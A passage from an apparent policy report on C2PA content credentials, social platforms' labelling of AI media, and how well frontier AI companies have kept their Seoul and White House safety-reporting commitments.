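If every check passes, the viewer knows which company or product signed the record and that neither the record nor the image has changed since. The record may still be inaccurate, because the signer wrote it. C2PA explains in its 2025 paper that Content Credentials do not establish whether provenance data is "true".

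This limit matters more for photographs than for AI images. A photographer can stage a scene, or post their own picture of a 2015 flood as if they took it this morning. The camera's signature is valid in both cases, though a reliable date in the record would expose the old photograph. OpenAI, however, gains nothing by falsely declaring that it made a picture, so a viewer has good reason to believe its record on an AI image.

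The two uses also face different attacks. An attacker can pass off an AI image as real by removing its record, which only requires taking a screenshot, but making a fake look like an authenticated photograph requires getting a trusted product to sign it.

### Who gets onto the list

The system depends on trusted products, so C2PA has to decide which ones to trust. At first it kept an unofficial, internally managed list. In June 2025 it opened a conformance programme for certificate authorities and for makers of signing products or checking software. A signing product has to go through the programme to get a certificate from an authority on the new trust list.

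According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, an applicant signs a legal agreement with C2PA, submits evidence such as diagrams and documentation, and answers questions from the programme's staff. The evidence covers how the product creates and stores its keys and how it resists misuse. The product's certificate states which of two assurance levels applies. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* reports that Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher level. C2PA publishes the list of approved products.

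C2PA's *FAQs* describe a "conformance and security evaluation", but applicants in the first phase only had to assert that they met the requirements, according to a summary of a May 2025 talk in Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025). Auditing was complex, and C2PA wanted to launch quickly. An early entry on that list therefore rested mostly on a company's own statement, backed by a review of the paperwork and a legal agreement. A company that lies to C2PA could lose its place on the list, which discourages false statements, but a paperwork review won't reveal a flaw that the company hasn't noticed.

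Another complaint about C2PA is that not everyone can afford to join. Anyone can use the standard without paying a licence fee, but certificate authorities set their own prices. *Big Tech’s standard for fighting AI fakes puts privacy on the line* (Goldman, 2025), an article in Fortune, reports the World Privacy Forum's concern that small news outlets and independent creators may fail to get trusted status, and that others will then discount their work. This hardly matters for AI images, because the developer signs them and its users need no certificate. It is a bigger problem for freelance photographers with older cameras, who would look less trustworthy through no fault of their own.

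### Nikon withdraws its certificates

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. Within about a week, a photographer who posts as Horshack found that a fault in one shooting mode could make the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service, according to the customer notice in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. Horshack later got a camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

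Horshack fed the camera a false picture and the camera signed it correctly, so he didn't have to break any cryptography. C2PA's FAQs describe faking Content Credentials as infeasible because a forger would have to defeat current cryptographic standards, but that is true only of someone who attacks the signature directly.

The suspension stopped new users from installing certificates. But cameras that already had one could keep signing as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's online service, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains. Nikon then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

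An issuer revokes a certificate by publishing a notice that nobody should rely on it anymore. The certificate inside each picture doesn't change, so revocation works only if the viewer's software checks for the notice. C2PA recommends that signing products save the certificate's status in the record, but a camera without a connection can't get that status when it signs. Checking software could also get the status directly from the issuer. *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, from heise online, reports that the online checking tools did not do this by default in September 2025 and continued to accept the forged pictures.

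Nikon therefore reacted fairly quickly but couldn't undo the damage alone. Revocation also took certificates away from owners who had done nothing wrong, because a forged picture and an honest one from the same camera carry equally good signatures. On the other hand, an outsider with a camera found the fault in about a week and published proof that others could examine. Few of the practices that AI companies have agreed on are as open to outside testing.

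### What happens on social platforms

Most people see AI images and videos in social media feeds. In February 2024, Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said it was important to help people know when photorealistic content came from AI. LinkedIn and Google made similar statements later that year.

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test of those statements. In October 2025, the newspaper made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials identifying it as AI-generated, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. None of them kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube indicated that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to open. Its label read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

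A Google spokesperson replied that adoption would "take time" and that the work was continuing. Meta, OpenAI, TikTok, Snapchat and X did not answer, and LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record. Meta and Pinterest had promised to use the standard to label images but had said nothing about video. The Post tested only one clip, which is enough to show that a platform removes metadata but not how often it labels AI content by other means.

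Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a much larger audit the same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. The only videos TikTok labelled were those made with its own tool.

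Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings. They told Indicator, without going on the record, that labelling was a work in progress and would improve. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI didn't respond. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind C2PA, conceded that display was "inconsistent" and said that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. Internal use may help with ranking or moderation, but it doesn't show the data to people viewing the picture.

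The repeat audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, came out in March 2026. It used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools on the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, by the standards body for news publishers, looked at which generators each platform recognised:

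| Platform | Share labelled (Indicator) | What it recognised (IPTC) |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Everything from Google and OpenAI, nothing from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI and Meta, not Google |
| YouTube | About 50% | Everything from OpenAI, nothing from Meta |
| TikTok | About a third | Nothing from Meta |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's images |

A platform that recognises every image from two of three generators and none from the third will score about 67% if the test uses the generators equally. Most of LinkedIn's and Pinterest's failures therefore seem to come from mismatched formats. Google and OpenAI put the AI label inside a C2PA record, but they used different versions of the standard, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's simpler one. Meta put the label in ordinary, unsigned photo metadata. Instagram appeared to read that format and ignore C2PA,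 although Meta, its owner, sits on C2PA's steering committee.

IPTC recommends that generators write the label in both formats, which would add very little to file size. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and only need the will. He is probably right about the formats. Resizing and compression take more engineering because a platform that alters an upload has to write a new record for it, but these companies already process every upload.

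Both audits probably overstate how often platforms label AI content. Indicator used tools from large companies that had promised to mark their output, and it didn't try to hide the content's origin. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, examined the posts users find when they search. It found labels on about half of the posts with AI imagery on TikTok and 23% of those on Instagram. The Instagram figure comes from 13 posts, so it could easily be far from the true rate. Still, it is hard to find any measurement showing that platforms label nearly all the AI content they carry.

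In the Post's test, OpenAI kept its promise because the video had a valid record when it left the company's servers, but the record did not help the viewer. The EU code's requirement for signed metadata applies to the companies that generate content, so it has the same weakness wherever platforms discard the record.

By late 2026, the platforms were trying other approaches. X was testing automatic tags for posts that may be AI-generated, according to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026). On 2 December, the day the EU marking duty reached existing systems, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Instagram was putting more of the responsibility on creators. The same day, *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Facebook was changing its rules to limit the reach of unlabelled AI content.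 Creators can label content that has lost its metadata, which software often can't do. But people who post fakes to deceive have the least reason to label them, and Facebook can only limit the reach of unlabelled AI content it detects.

### The privacy objection

Some people have good reasons not to want a detailed history attached to their pictures. Kaye and Dixon point out that a C2PA record can include the time, exact location, camera make and every edit. Software can collect this automatically and pass it to any other system that reads the format. They quote an election specialist who tested the technology on an observation mission and warned of "the threat of persecution through metadata" that identifies a phone and its owner.

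C2PA's main answer, given in its FAQs, is that the core standard does not support attributing content to individuals or organisations, to protect privacy as far as possible. The coalition removed all references to personal and organisational identity in version 2.0, in January 2024, according to a presentation for IPTC (Quinn, 2025). The signature still identifies the product that made the record, but not its user.

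However, a separate group began work on an identity extension the following month. It lets creators attach a verified name, using evidence such as social media accounts or government identity documents. Many photographers want this because it helps them claim credit for their work, but a government could require it. In its own assessment of possible harms, which Kaye and Dixon quote at length, C2PA recognises that governments could use certificates to suppress speech or persecute journalists.

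The coalition also responds that users can choose how much to share. "The choice is always yours," Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe, who chairs its technical working group, told a critic in 2021. The standard asks toolmakers to get consent first and lets users delete some details, such as location. They can't delete the list of edits, and the new record shows that they removed something. If a copy of the earlier record is still online, someone may be able to use a watermark to find the deleted details. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* acknowledges this risk and recommends warning creators about it.

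C2PA can't force anyone to follow that advice, and Goldman reports that TikTok opted its users in automatically. Users also become less free to choose as the standard spreads, because viewers and platforms may start to distrust pictures without a record. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) expects that platforms could soon favour content with a verified origin, and he describes ways for people in war zones or at protests to sign anonymously or under a pseudonym. His proposals are promising, but they protect only the signer's name, and a time and place can be enough to identify someone.

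The objection is much weaker for AI-generated images. A record only needs to identify the generator to tell viewers that a picture is artificial, and the White House pledge called for nothing more in a mark. The main danger is recording the prompt, which C2PA allows a developer to include as one of the image's ingredients. A prompt can contain a person's name, a medical problem or a business plan, and a developer can mark the image without it.

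## Promises to report on frontier models, 2024 to 2025

Companies had a common format for signing images, C2PA, but no equivalent for model reporting. The White House pledges called for a report on each significant release but didn't say what a company should do if the reported tests went badly. In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments got a larger group of companies to promise to decide this in advance and publish their decisions.

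### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Elon Musk's xAI was an important addition because it had never signed the White House pledges. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Nvidia, the start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

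Unlike the 2023 pledges, the main promise had a deadline. Each company would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in the AGORA policy archive, required companies to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how they would stay below them, and describe what they would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy the model at all. Under the commitments, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the text does not specify who should be able to do so.

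The signatories also reaffirmed several practices from the 2023 pledges, including public reports on their models and ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images. Companies had a deadline for their frameworks but not for any of these practices, including the report on any particular model.

The commitment to "public transparency" lets a company withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company makes that judgment itself. It should still share the withheld details with "trusted actors", including its home government, "as appropriate". The home government is that of the country where the company is headquartered, so co-hosting the summit gave Britain no specific claim to information from American developers. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*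 (2025) examines how this clause fits with the promise to assess risks before a model is finished. At that stage, outsiders have no product to test and depend on what the company shares.

Companies also agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their models and their adherence to their own frameworks, so a company that involves no outsiders could keep the promise by saying so.

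### Who met the deadline

In March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed 12 companies with a published framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and it had proposed such frameworks in 2023. Several of the companies published their frameworks in the last days before the Paris summit, and xAI's was only a draft.

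The count left out eight of the 20 signatories. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without addressing severe risks in a framework, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had published nothing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also says eight companies broke the promise, apparently not counting what IBM and Samsung published. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, although MiniMax and 01.AI had signed only three days before the deadline. METR still counted the same 12 frameworks in December 2025.

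The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, used a stricter test, checking whether the original 16 signatories had delivered every component they promised. It announced that most had not, and named Meta and xAI as well as Mistral, even though Meta and xAI had published documents.

This promise was still fairly easy to check, because anyone could look for a framework on a company's website on 10 February and compare it with the Seoul text.

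### What the frameworks had in common

METR looked for nine elements that it had first found in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It repeated the count in December, after several companies had revised their documents:

| Element | Frameworks with it, March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 of 12 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
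| Safeguards on released models | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting release | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 | 9 |
| Internal or external oversight | 10 | 12 |
| Plans to update the framework | 12 | 12 |

In March, the only element that all 12 policies shared was a plan to change the policy later. Four had no conditions for halting a release, although every signatory had promised in Seoul not to release a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds. The three without capability thresholds are easier to defend, because the Seoul text also allows thresholds based on other factors, such as estimates of risk.

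Most of the companies test whether their models can help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, or automate AI research. Outside those areas they differ a good deal. Cohere concentrates on harms to its business customers, including discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Between METR's two counts, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of threats and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own.

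METR's table records whether an element is present, not how firmly a company commits to it. For example, xAI's draft described thresholds and procedures that "could be used", and the final version describes ones that xAI "may utilize". Neither wording obliges xAI to use them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that companies tended to promise to develop safeguards rather than specify them in advance, leaving outsiders little to assess before a danger appears. Several also measured risk relative to competitors. If each company accepts a danger because a rival has already released something similar, they can all lower their standards without breaking a promise.

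A company can write a precise safety framework and still not follow it. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), customers, governments and other developers often cannot tell whether a company is complying with its framework. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

### The Forum's reporting tiers

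The Frontier Model Forum tries to turn these separate documents into common practice. Its staff compare what members already do and discuss the differences with specialists. In biology, for instance, it held working group meetings every two months with biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies. The Forum then publishes an "issue brief" describing where experts agree and where they still disagree. The briefs are recommendations, and the Forum doesn't report on which members follow them.

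The most relevant brief for model reporting is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025. Because details of these tests can spread dangerous knowledge, or simply draw attention to the idea of misusing AI, the Forum sorts the information into three tiers:

| Tier | Who gets the information | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | The research question, the type of test, participants' expertise, models tested, sample tasks, how the evaluators analysed the results, main findings and limitations |
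| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, and how testers enhanced the model |
| Private | The developer and, where relevant, the evaluator, deployer or national security agencies | Exploitable flaws in a specific model, details of training data, and private test sets |

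Suppose a company tests a model on 200 unpublished questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures. The public report would describe the test in general terms, give the model's overall score and any human scores, and include one question, perhaps with the name of the virus removed. A trusted researcher could also learn which route to a weapon the questions represent and how the testers set up the model. Only the developer, the evaluator and any security agency that needed them would have the full set of questions. If the company used a public benchmark instead, it would publish the methods and results in full.

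The Forum suggests that a company could share a flaw from the private tier more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

The weakest part of the scheme is its treatment of enhancements. A model often scores higher if testers give it search tools, extra training or software that breaks a task into steps. A reader who doesn't know what the testers tried can't tell whether a low score means the model is harmless or the testing was half-hearted. Many of the experts wanted this information to be public, but the Forum didn't find enough agreement and put it in the trusted tier. It suggests publishing something less specific, such as the number of hours testers spent on enhancements. That would help, but working by consensus still means the public gets less information when experts disagree.

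Several items, including the models tested, the sample tasks, the analysis and the main findings, can also move to a more restricted tier depending on the results. Some experts told the Forum that a company should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because others need to check the claim. If a model crosses a threshold, the company may publish little more than the overall level of risk. This is a sensible precaution, but readers may learn least about the most dangerous models. They also can't tell whether a company left out a result because it was hazardous or because it was embarrassing.

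An outsider can still use the public tier as a checklist for a system card. A missing statement of limitations, for example, is hard to justify on security grounds.

### A shared threshold in six wordings

The Forum published briefs on thresholds in general in February 2025 and on biology in May, then a longer technical report in June. Developers could set thresholds by the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger. They could also estimate the probability and severity of harm directly, which is more relevant but very hard to do reliably. Most have compromised by basing thresholds on a model's capabilities.

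The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that all six members used some version of the same biological threshold. A model crosses it by significantly helping people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with what they could do using other resources. The wording in May 2025 varied:

| Company | Whom the model would have to help | Compared with |
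|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert | Other publicly available research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or technical background | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | Not stated |
| Meta | A small group with low or moderate skills | Other available research and tools |
| Microsoft | Someone with, for example, a science degree ("high"), or with low skills ("critical") | Not stated |
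| OpenAI | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |

The result can depend on which baseline a company uses. If a rival's public model already gives novices a lot of help and a company builds one that is equally good, the new model adds almost nothing compared with the tools available today, but all of its help counts when the baseline is 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Forum leaves the choice of baseline open. It acknowledges that a fixed year prevents this "shifting goalpost", but warns that it may become too inflexible as other risks change.

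It also does not define "significant". The members use that word or a near-synonym such as "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that this makes it harder to compare companies consistently. It does not specify which tests are enough, either. It recommends combining several kinds of evidence, because a single test is unlikely to be conclusive, but says that the right combination is still unclear. Two careful companies could therefore test the same model, follow the Forum's advice and reach opposite conclusions.

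### What the members share privately

In March 2025 the members also agreed to share information that they would not publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories: flaws in models, such as new jailbreaks; threats, such as groups trying to break into a developer's systems; and worrying capabilities, for instance in cyberattacks or weapons development. Sharing is voluntary, and at first only members could take part.

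There is a good case for keeping this private. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, and publishing it before both companies have fixed it would help attackers. Under the agreement, recipients may use the information to improve safeguards, safety tests or threat detection, for example, but not to build a better commercial product.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for requests in biology and cybersecurity that could have legitimate or harmful purposes. The Forum planned to invite other frontier developers to join a trial. The update did not say how many items members had exchanged, which companies had contributed or which flaws they had fixed as a result, so readers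 could not tell from it whether one company had done nearly all the sharing.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes this channel from reporting to a regulator. Information sharing is continuous, mutual and usually voluntary. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority after a specific event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is containing the damage. A company that discovers a new jailbreak before anyone has misused it might warn its rivals through the Forum, but it might have to notify the government if someone used the jailbreak to cause serious harm.

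The Forum wants to keep the two channels separate. It argues that companies will share less if telling a rival about a near miss can trigger a legal duty to report it. It also warns that broad reporting rules would overwhelm regulators with minor cases. Both arguments are reasonable, and aviation has long relied on protected channels for near misses. But the Forum's members would be among the companies required to report, so they have an interest in a narrow definition of an incident. Events outside that definition can stay in a channel that the public can't see and regulators usually can't either.

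That month, the Frontier Model Forum told a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it has no role in mandatory incident reporting. In June, its executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that the Forum's website provides public information on frontier risks and safety practices, alongside the private channel (Meserole, 2026). Outsiders can therefore study the Forum's advice in detail, but they mostly have to rely on the members' own accounts of how they use it.

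### The G7 questionnaire

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more public system. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. On 7 February 2025, the OECD launched a questionnaire to show how organisations apply the code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* bases the questions on the code's 11 actions and covers practices such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. Organisations also describe how they mark AI-generated content, so this is one of the few places where a company reports on its marking and its model testing together.

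Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that promised to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese technology and telecoms firms, but not Meta or xAI. The first answers were due by 15 April 2025. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, counts 19 published that month. The OECD's September analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covered 20 organisations, and the OECD has since put the first-round total at 25. According to the OECD (2025), respondents included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as advisory, research and educational institutions.

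The answers are public online but hard to compare. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's policy observatory, notes that most organisations described their risk management in general terms and gave few numbers. Some answered for a particular model, others answered for the whole company, and some marked questions as "not applicable". A company can truthfully write that it tests its models for dangerous capabilities without revealing whether the latest one passed.

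The OECD publishes and analyses the answers but does not certify them. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* reports that participants appear under the Hiroshima process's brand and that the OECD says this is not an endorsement. Readers therefore have to spot false or evasive answers themselves, and they usually have only the company's other publications to check them against.

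The OECD encourages participants to update their answers every year, which would at least show whether a company's account changes. In May 2026 it introduced a shorter process to attract small and medium-sized businesses (OECD, 2026). That should bring in more participants, but the largest developers need harder questions more than an easier form, since they already had the staff to fill in a long one.

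### Three disputed releases

In 2025, three companies released well-known models without the documentation that critics expected.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and made it available to free users within days. It published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after launch. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, had told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had tested the model for safety, and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. The first card was six pages long and, as several experts complained, didn't mention Google's own safety framework. Google published more detailed safety information later.

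On 29 August, TIME reported that 60 UK parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a fixed schedule, and to name the outside bodies that test each model. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute had examined Gemini 2.5.

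The letter was right about deployment. Neither the White House pledges nor the Seoul commitments exempt experimental models, and a product that anyone can use for free is a public release in any ordinary sense. But neither text sets a deadline for publication. The Seoul text requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it, but not to publish the assessment by then. Google was therefore late by any reasonable standard, though it didn't clearly break the promise as written. Similarly, the promise to explain outsiders' involvement doesn't require an explanation for each model. Google's eventual documentation was fairly good by industry standards. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) chose Gemini 2.5 Pro's report as one of three from that spring with some of the most detailed accounts of chemical and biological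 testing.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and would not get a system card. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT a month later, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was not more intelligent than OpenAI's o3. The same day, OpenAI launched a web page with some safety results for its models, including GPT-4.1.

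OpenAI has the strongest defence of the three companies. The Seoul commitments cover models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, and the White House pledges set an even higher threshold. GPT-4.1 was good at coding but trailed OpenAI's own reasoning models on many other tasks, and outsiders could confirm that with public tests. OpenAI probably broke no promise, but its defence shows that both agreements can leave out a company's most widely used model if that model isn't its most capable.

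xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and called it the most intelligent model in the world, so it could hardly argue that the model was not at the frontier. It published no model card at the time. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI criticised it publicly, and although they worked for competitors, anyone could verify that the card was missing. The closest thing to a reply came from Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, who wrote on X that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results. xAI published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the release.

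xAI also had no deadline for publishing its model card, and the White House pledges never applied to it. It more clearly broke a commitment by not publishing a finished framework by the Paris summit, the deadline set in Seoul. Its draft did not commit the company to following the procedures it described, and xAI missed its own target of finalising the draft by May. The final version appeared on the same day as the Grok 4 card, more than six months after the Seoul deadline.

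Disputes of this kind continued into 2026. Google's own framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that when asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. The increase looks material whichever model Deep Think runs on, but no independent body had the authority to rule on it before the release.

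## Researchers score the companies' promises, 2023 to 2026

The disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 each concerned one company and one missing document. Researchers have also scored many companies against the same list of questions. In August 2025, two years after the first companies signed the White House pledges, Wang and colleagues did this for those pledges.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators by turning phrases from the pledges into yes-or-no questions. Four indicators cover watermarking and provenance, and seven cover public reporting. The pledges never define success, so the team wrote its own criteria. For example, a company gets the point for reporting safety evaluations only if the tests cover severe risks, such as weapons or child safety, and not just offensive or biased answers.

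Scoring 16 companies on 30 indicators produced 480 scores. Two of the authors assigned each score separately, with a source and a quote to justify it, and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team discussed the rest. All the evidence came from the companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024.

The average was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The individual scores in the paper's appendix add up to these averages:

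| Commitment | Points awarded | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 59 of 64 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 72 of 112 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 35 of 64 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 33 of 64 | 52% |
| Red-teaming | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 11 of 48 | 23% |

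The paper's abstract gives 17% for the security of model weights, which matches 8 of 48 points. The total is 11 if it includes the three points Palantir received by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it didn't develop frontier models. Eleven companies scored zero, but a company may have good reasons not to publish details of its defences that could help thieves. Wang and colleagues partly accept this, but reply that each of the three practices had been disclosed by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more.

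### Why watermarking scored 92%

Fourteen companies met all four watermarking indicators. Stability AI met three, missing the one for audio. Apple met none, because it had published no evidence of carrying out its announced plan to label AI images in their metadata. The average is therefore (14 × 100 + 75 + 0) ÷ 16, or 92%.

However, eight of the fourteen received the four points by default. The researchers judged each company mainly on its flagship model, and those of Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI didn't generate images or audio. Amazon got its audio point the same way. In total, 33 of the 59 points went to companies that didn't make the relevant kind of content. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this raised the score. Without the eight companies, the average is about 84%, still the highest for any commitment.

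Default points also raised the overall results. Four points out of 30 are worth 13 percentage points, more than a third of Inflection's total of 37%. Excluding all default points and the questions they were given for lowers the average for all companies from 53% to 49%.

The researchers gave the other points for published evidence that a company marks its content. Amazon had stated that every image and video from its Nova models carried a watermark. Meta got its image point for visible labels, which anyone can crop out. The pledge called for "robust" mechanisms, but a company could meet the scoring criterion by developing and implementing any mechanism. The researchers didn't generate any images or run any detectors, so a watermark that a screenshot could remove would have earned the same point as a more durable one.

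Google and Meta both scored 100%, although Indicator later found their platforms failing to label content from their own generators. The pledge didn't require platforms to display labels, so a score of 100% didn't mean that people could recognise these companies' AI images.

### What companies reported, and what they left out

The 64% for public reporting also combines very different things:

| What the company reports | Companies with the point, of 16 |
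|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 |
| Societal risks, such as bias | 7 |
| Safety evaluations that cover severe risks | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

Companies earned 86% of the points in the first four rows and 35% in the last three. Reporting what a model can do is good advertising, and a list of banned uses helps protect the company if a customer misbehaves, but test results can embarrass the company. Amazon and Google, for instance, described their adversarial testing without publishing the results.

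Because every point counts equally, very different reports can get the same score. OpenAI and Cohere both met five of the seven indicators, but OpenAI missed the points for limitations and appropriate uses, while Cohere missed those for severe risks and adversarial testing, which matter far more to someone worried about dangerous models.

Some of the individual decisions are debatable. Google got the point for limitations with a short section at the end of a technical report, and Cohere got it by listing the languages its model supports. OpenAI's system card discussed several safety problems, but the company lost the point because the card didn't describe the limitations comprehensively. Meta lost the societal-risk point because it had reported tests on weapons, cyberattacks and child safety but not on bias. The researchers gave OpenAI that point, citing weapons and effects on occupations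 but not bias. One point changes a company's total by 3.3 percentage points, the same as the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, so their order means little. The gap between either of them and Apple is far too large for such decisions to explain.

Other assessors also disagreed about the same evidence. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that, a year after the pledges, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked companies' safety efforts for AI Lab Watch, said OpenAI's programme for rewarding people who report flaws excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for including them, citing an OpenAI document from 2023. A later change to the programme can't easily explain the disagreement, because that document is older than Stein-Perlman's complaint.

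### Do Forum members behave better?

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum's guidance may have improved their conduct, but its entry requirements also select companies that do well in a review of documents. The pledges also apply more directly to its members, since companies like Palantir and Scale AI had fewer frontier models to test or report on. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, because Apple and Nvidia are enormous but scored 13% and 50%.

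Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Each member received two points for information sharing simply because it belonged to the Forum. Without those two indicators, the difference shrinks from about 34 percentage points to about 30. The points were also generous, because the members didn't announce their formal information-sharing agreement until March 2025, three months after the cut-off, although they may have shared information informally before then.

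Wang and colleagues found that early signatories also scored higher. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. But six of those seven are the Forum's members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September group's average. Inflection is a poor test case because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in early 2024, but its score doesn't support the idea that signing early made the difference.

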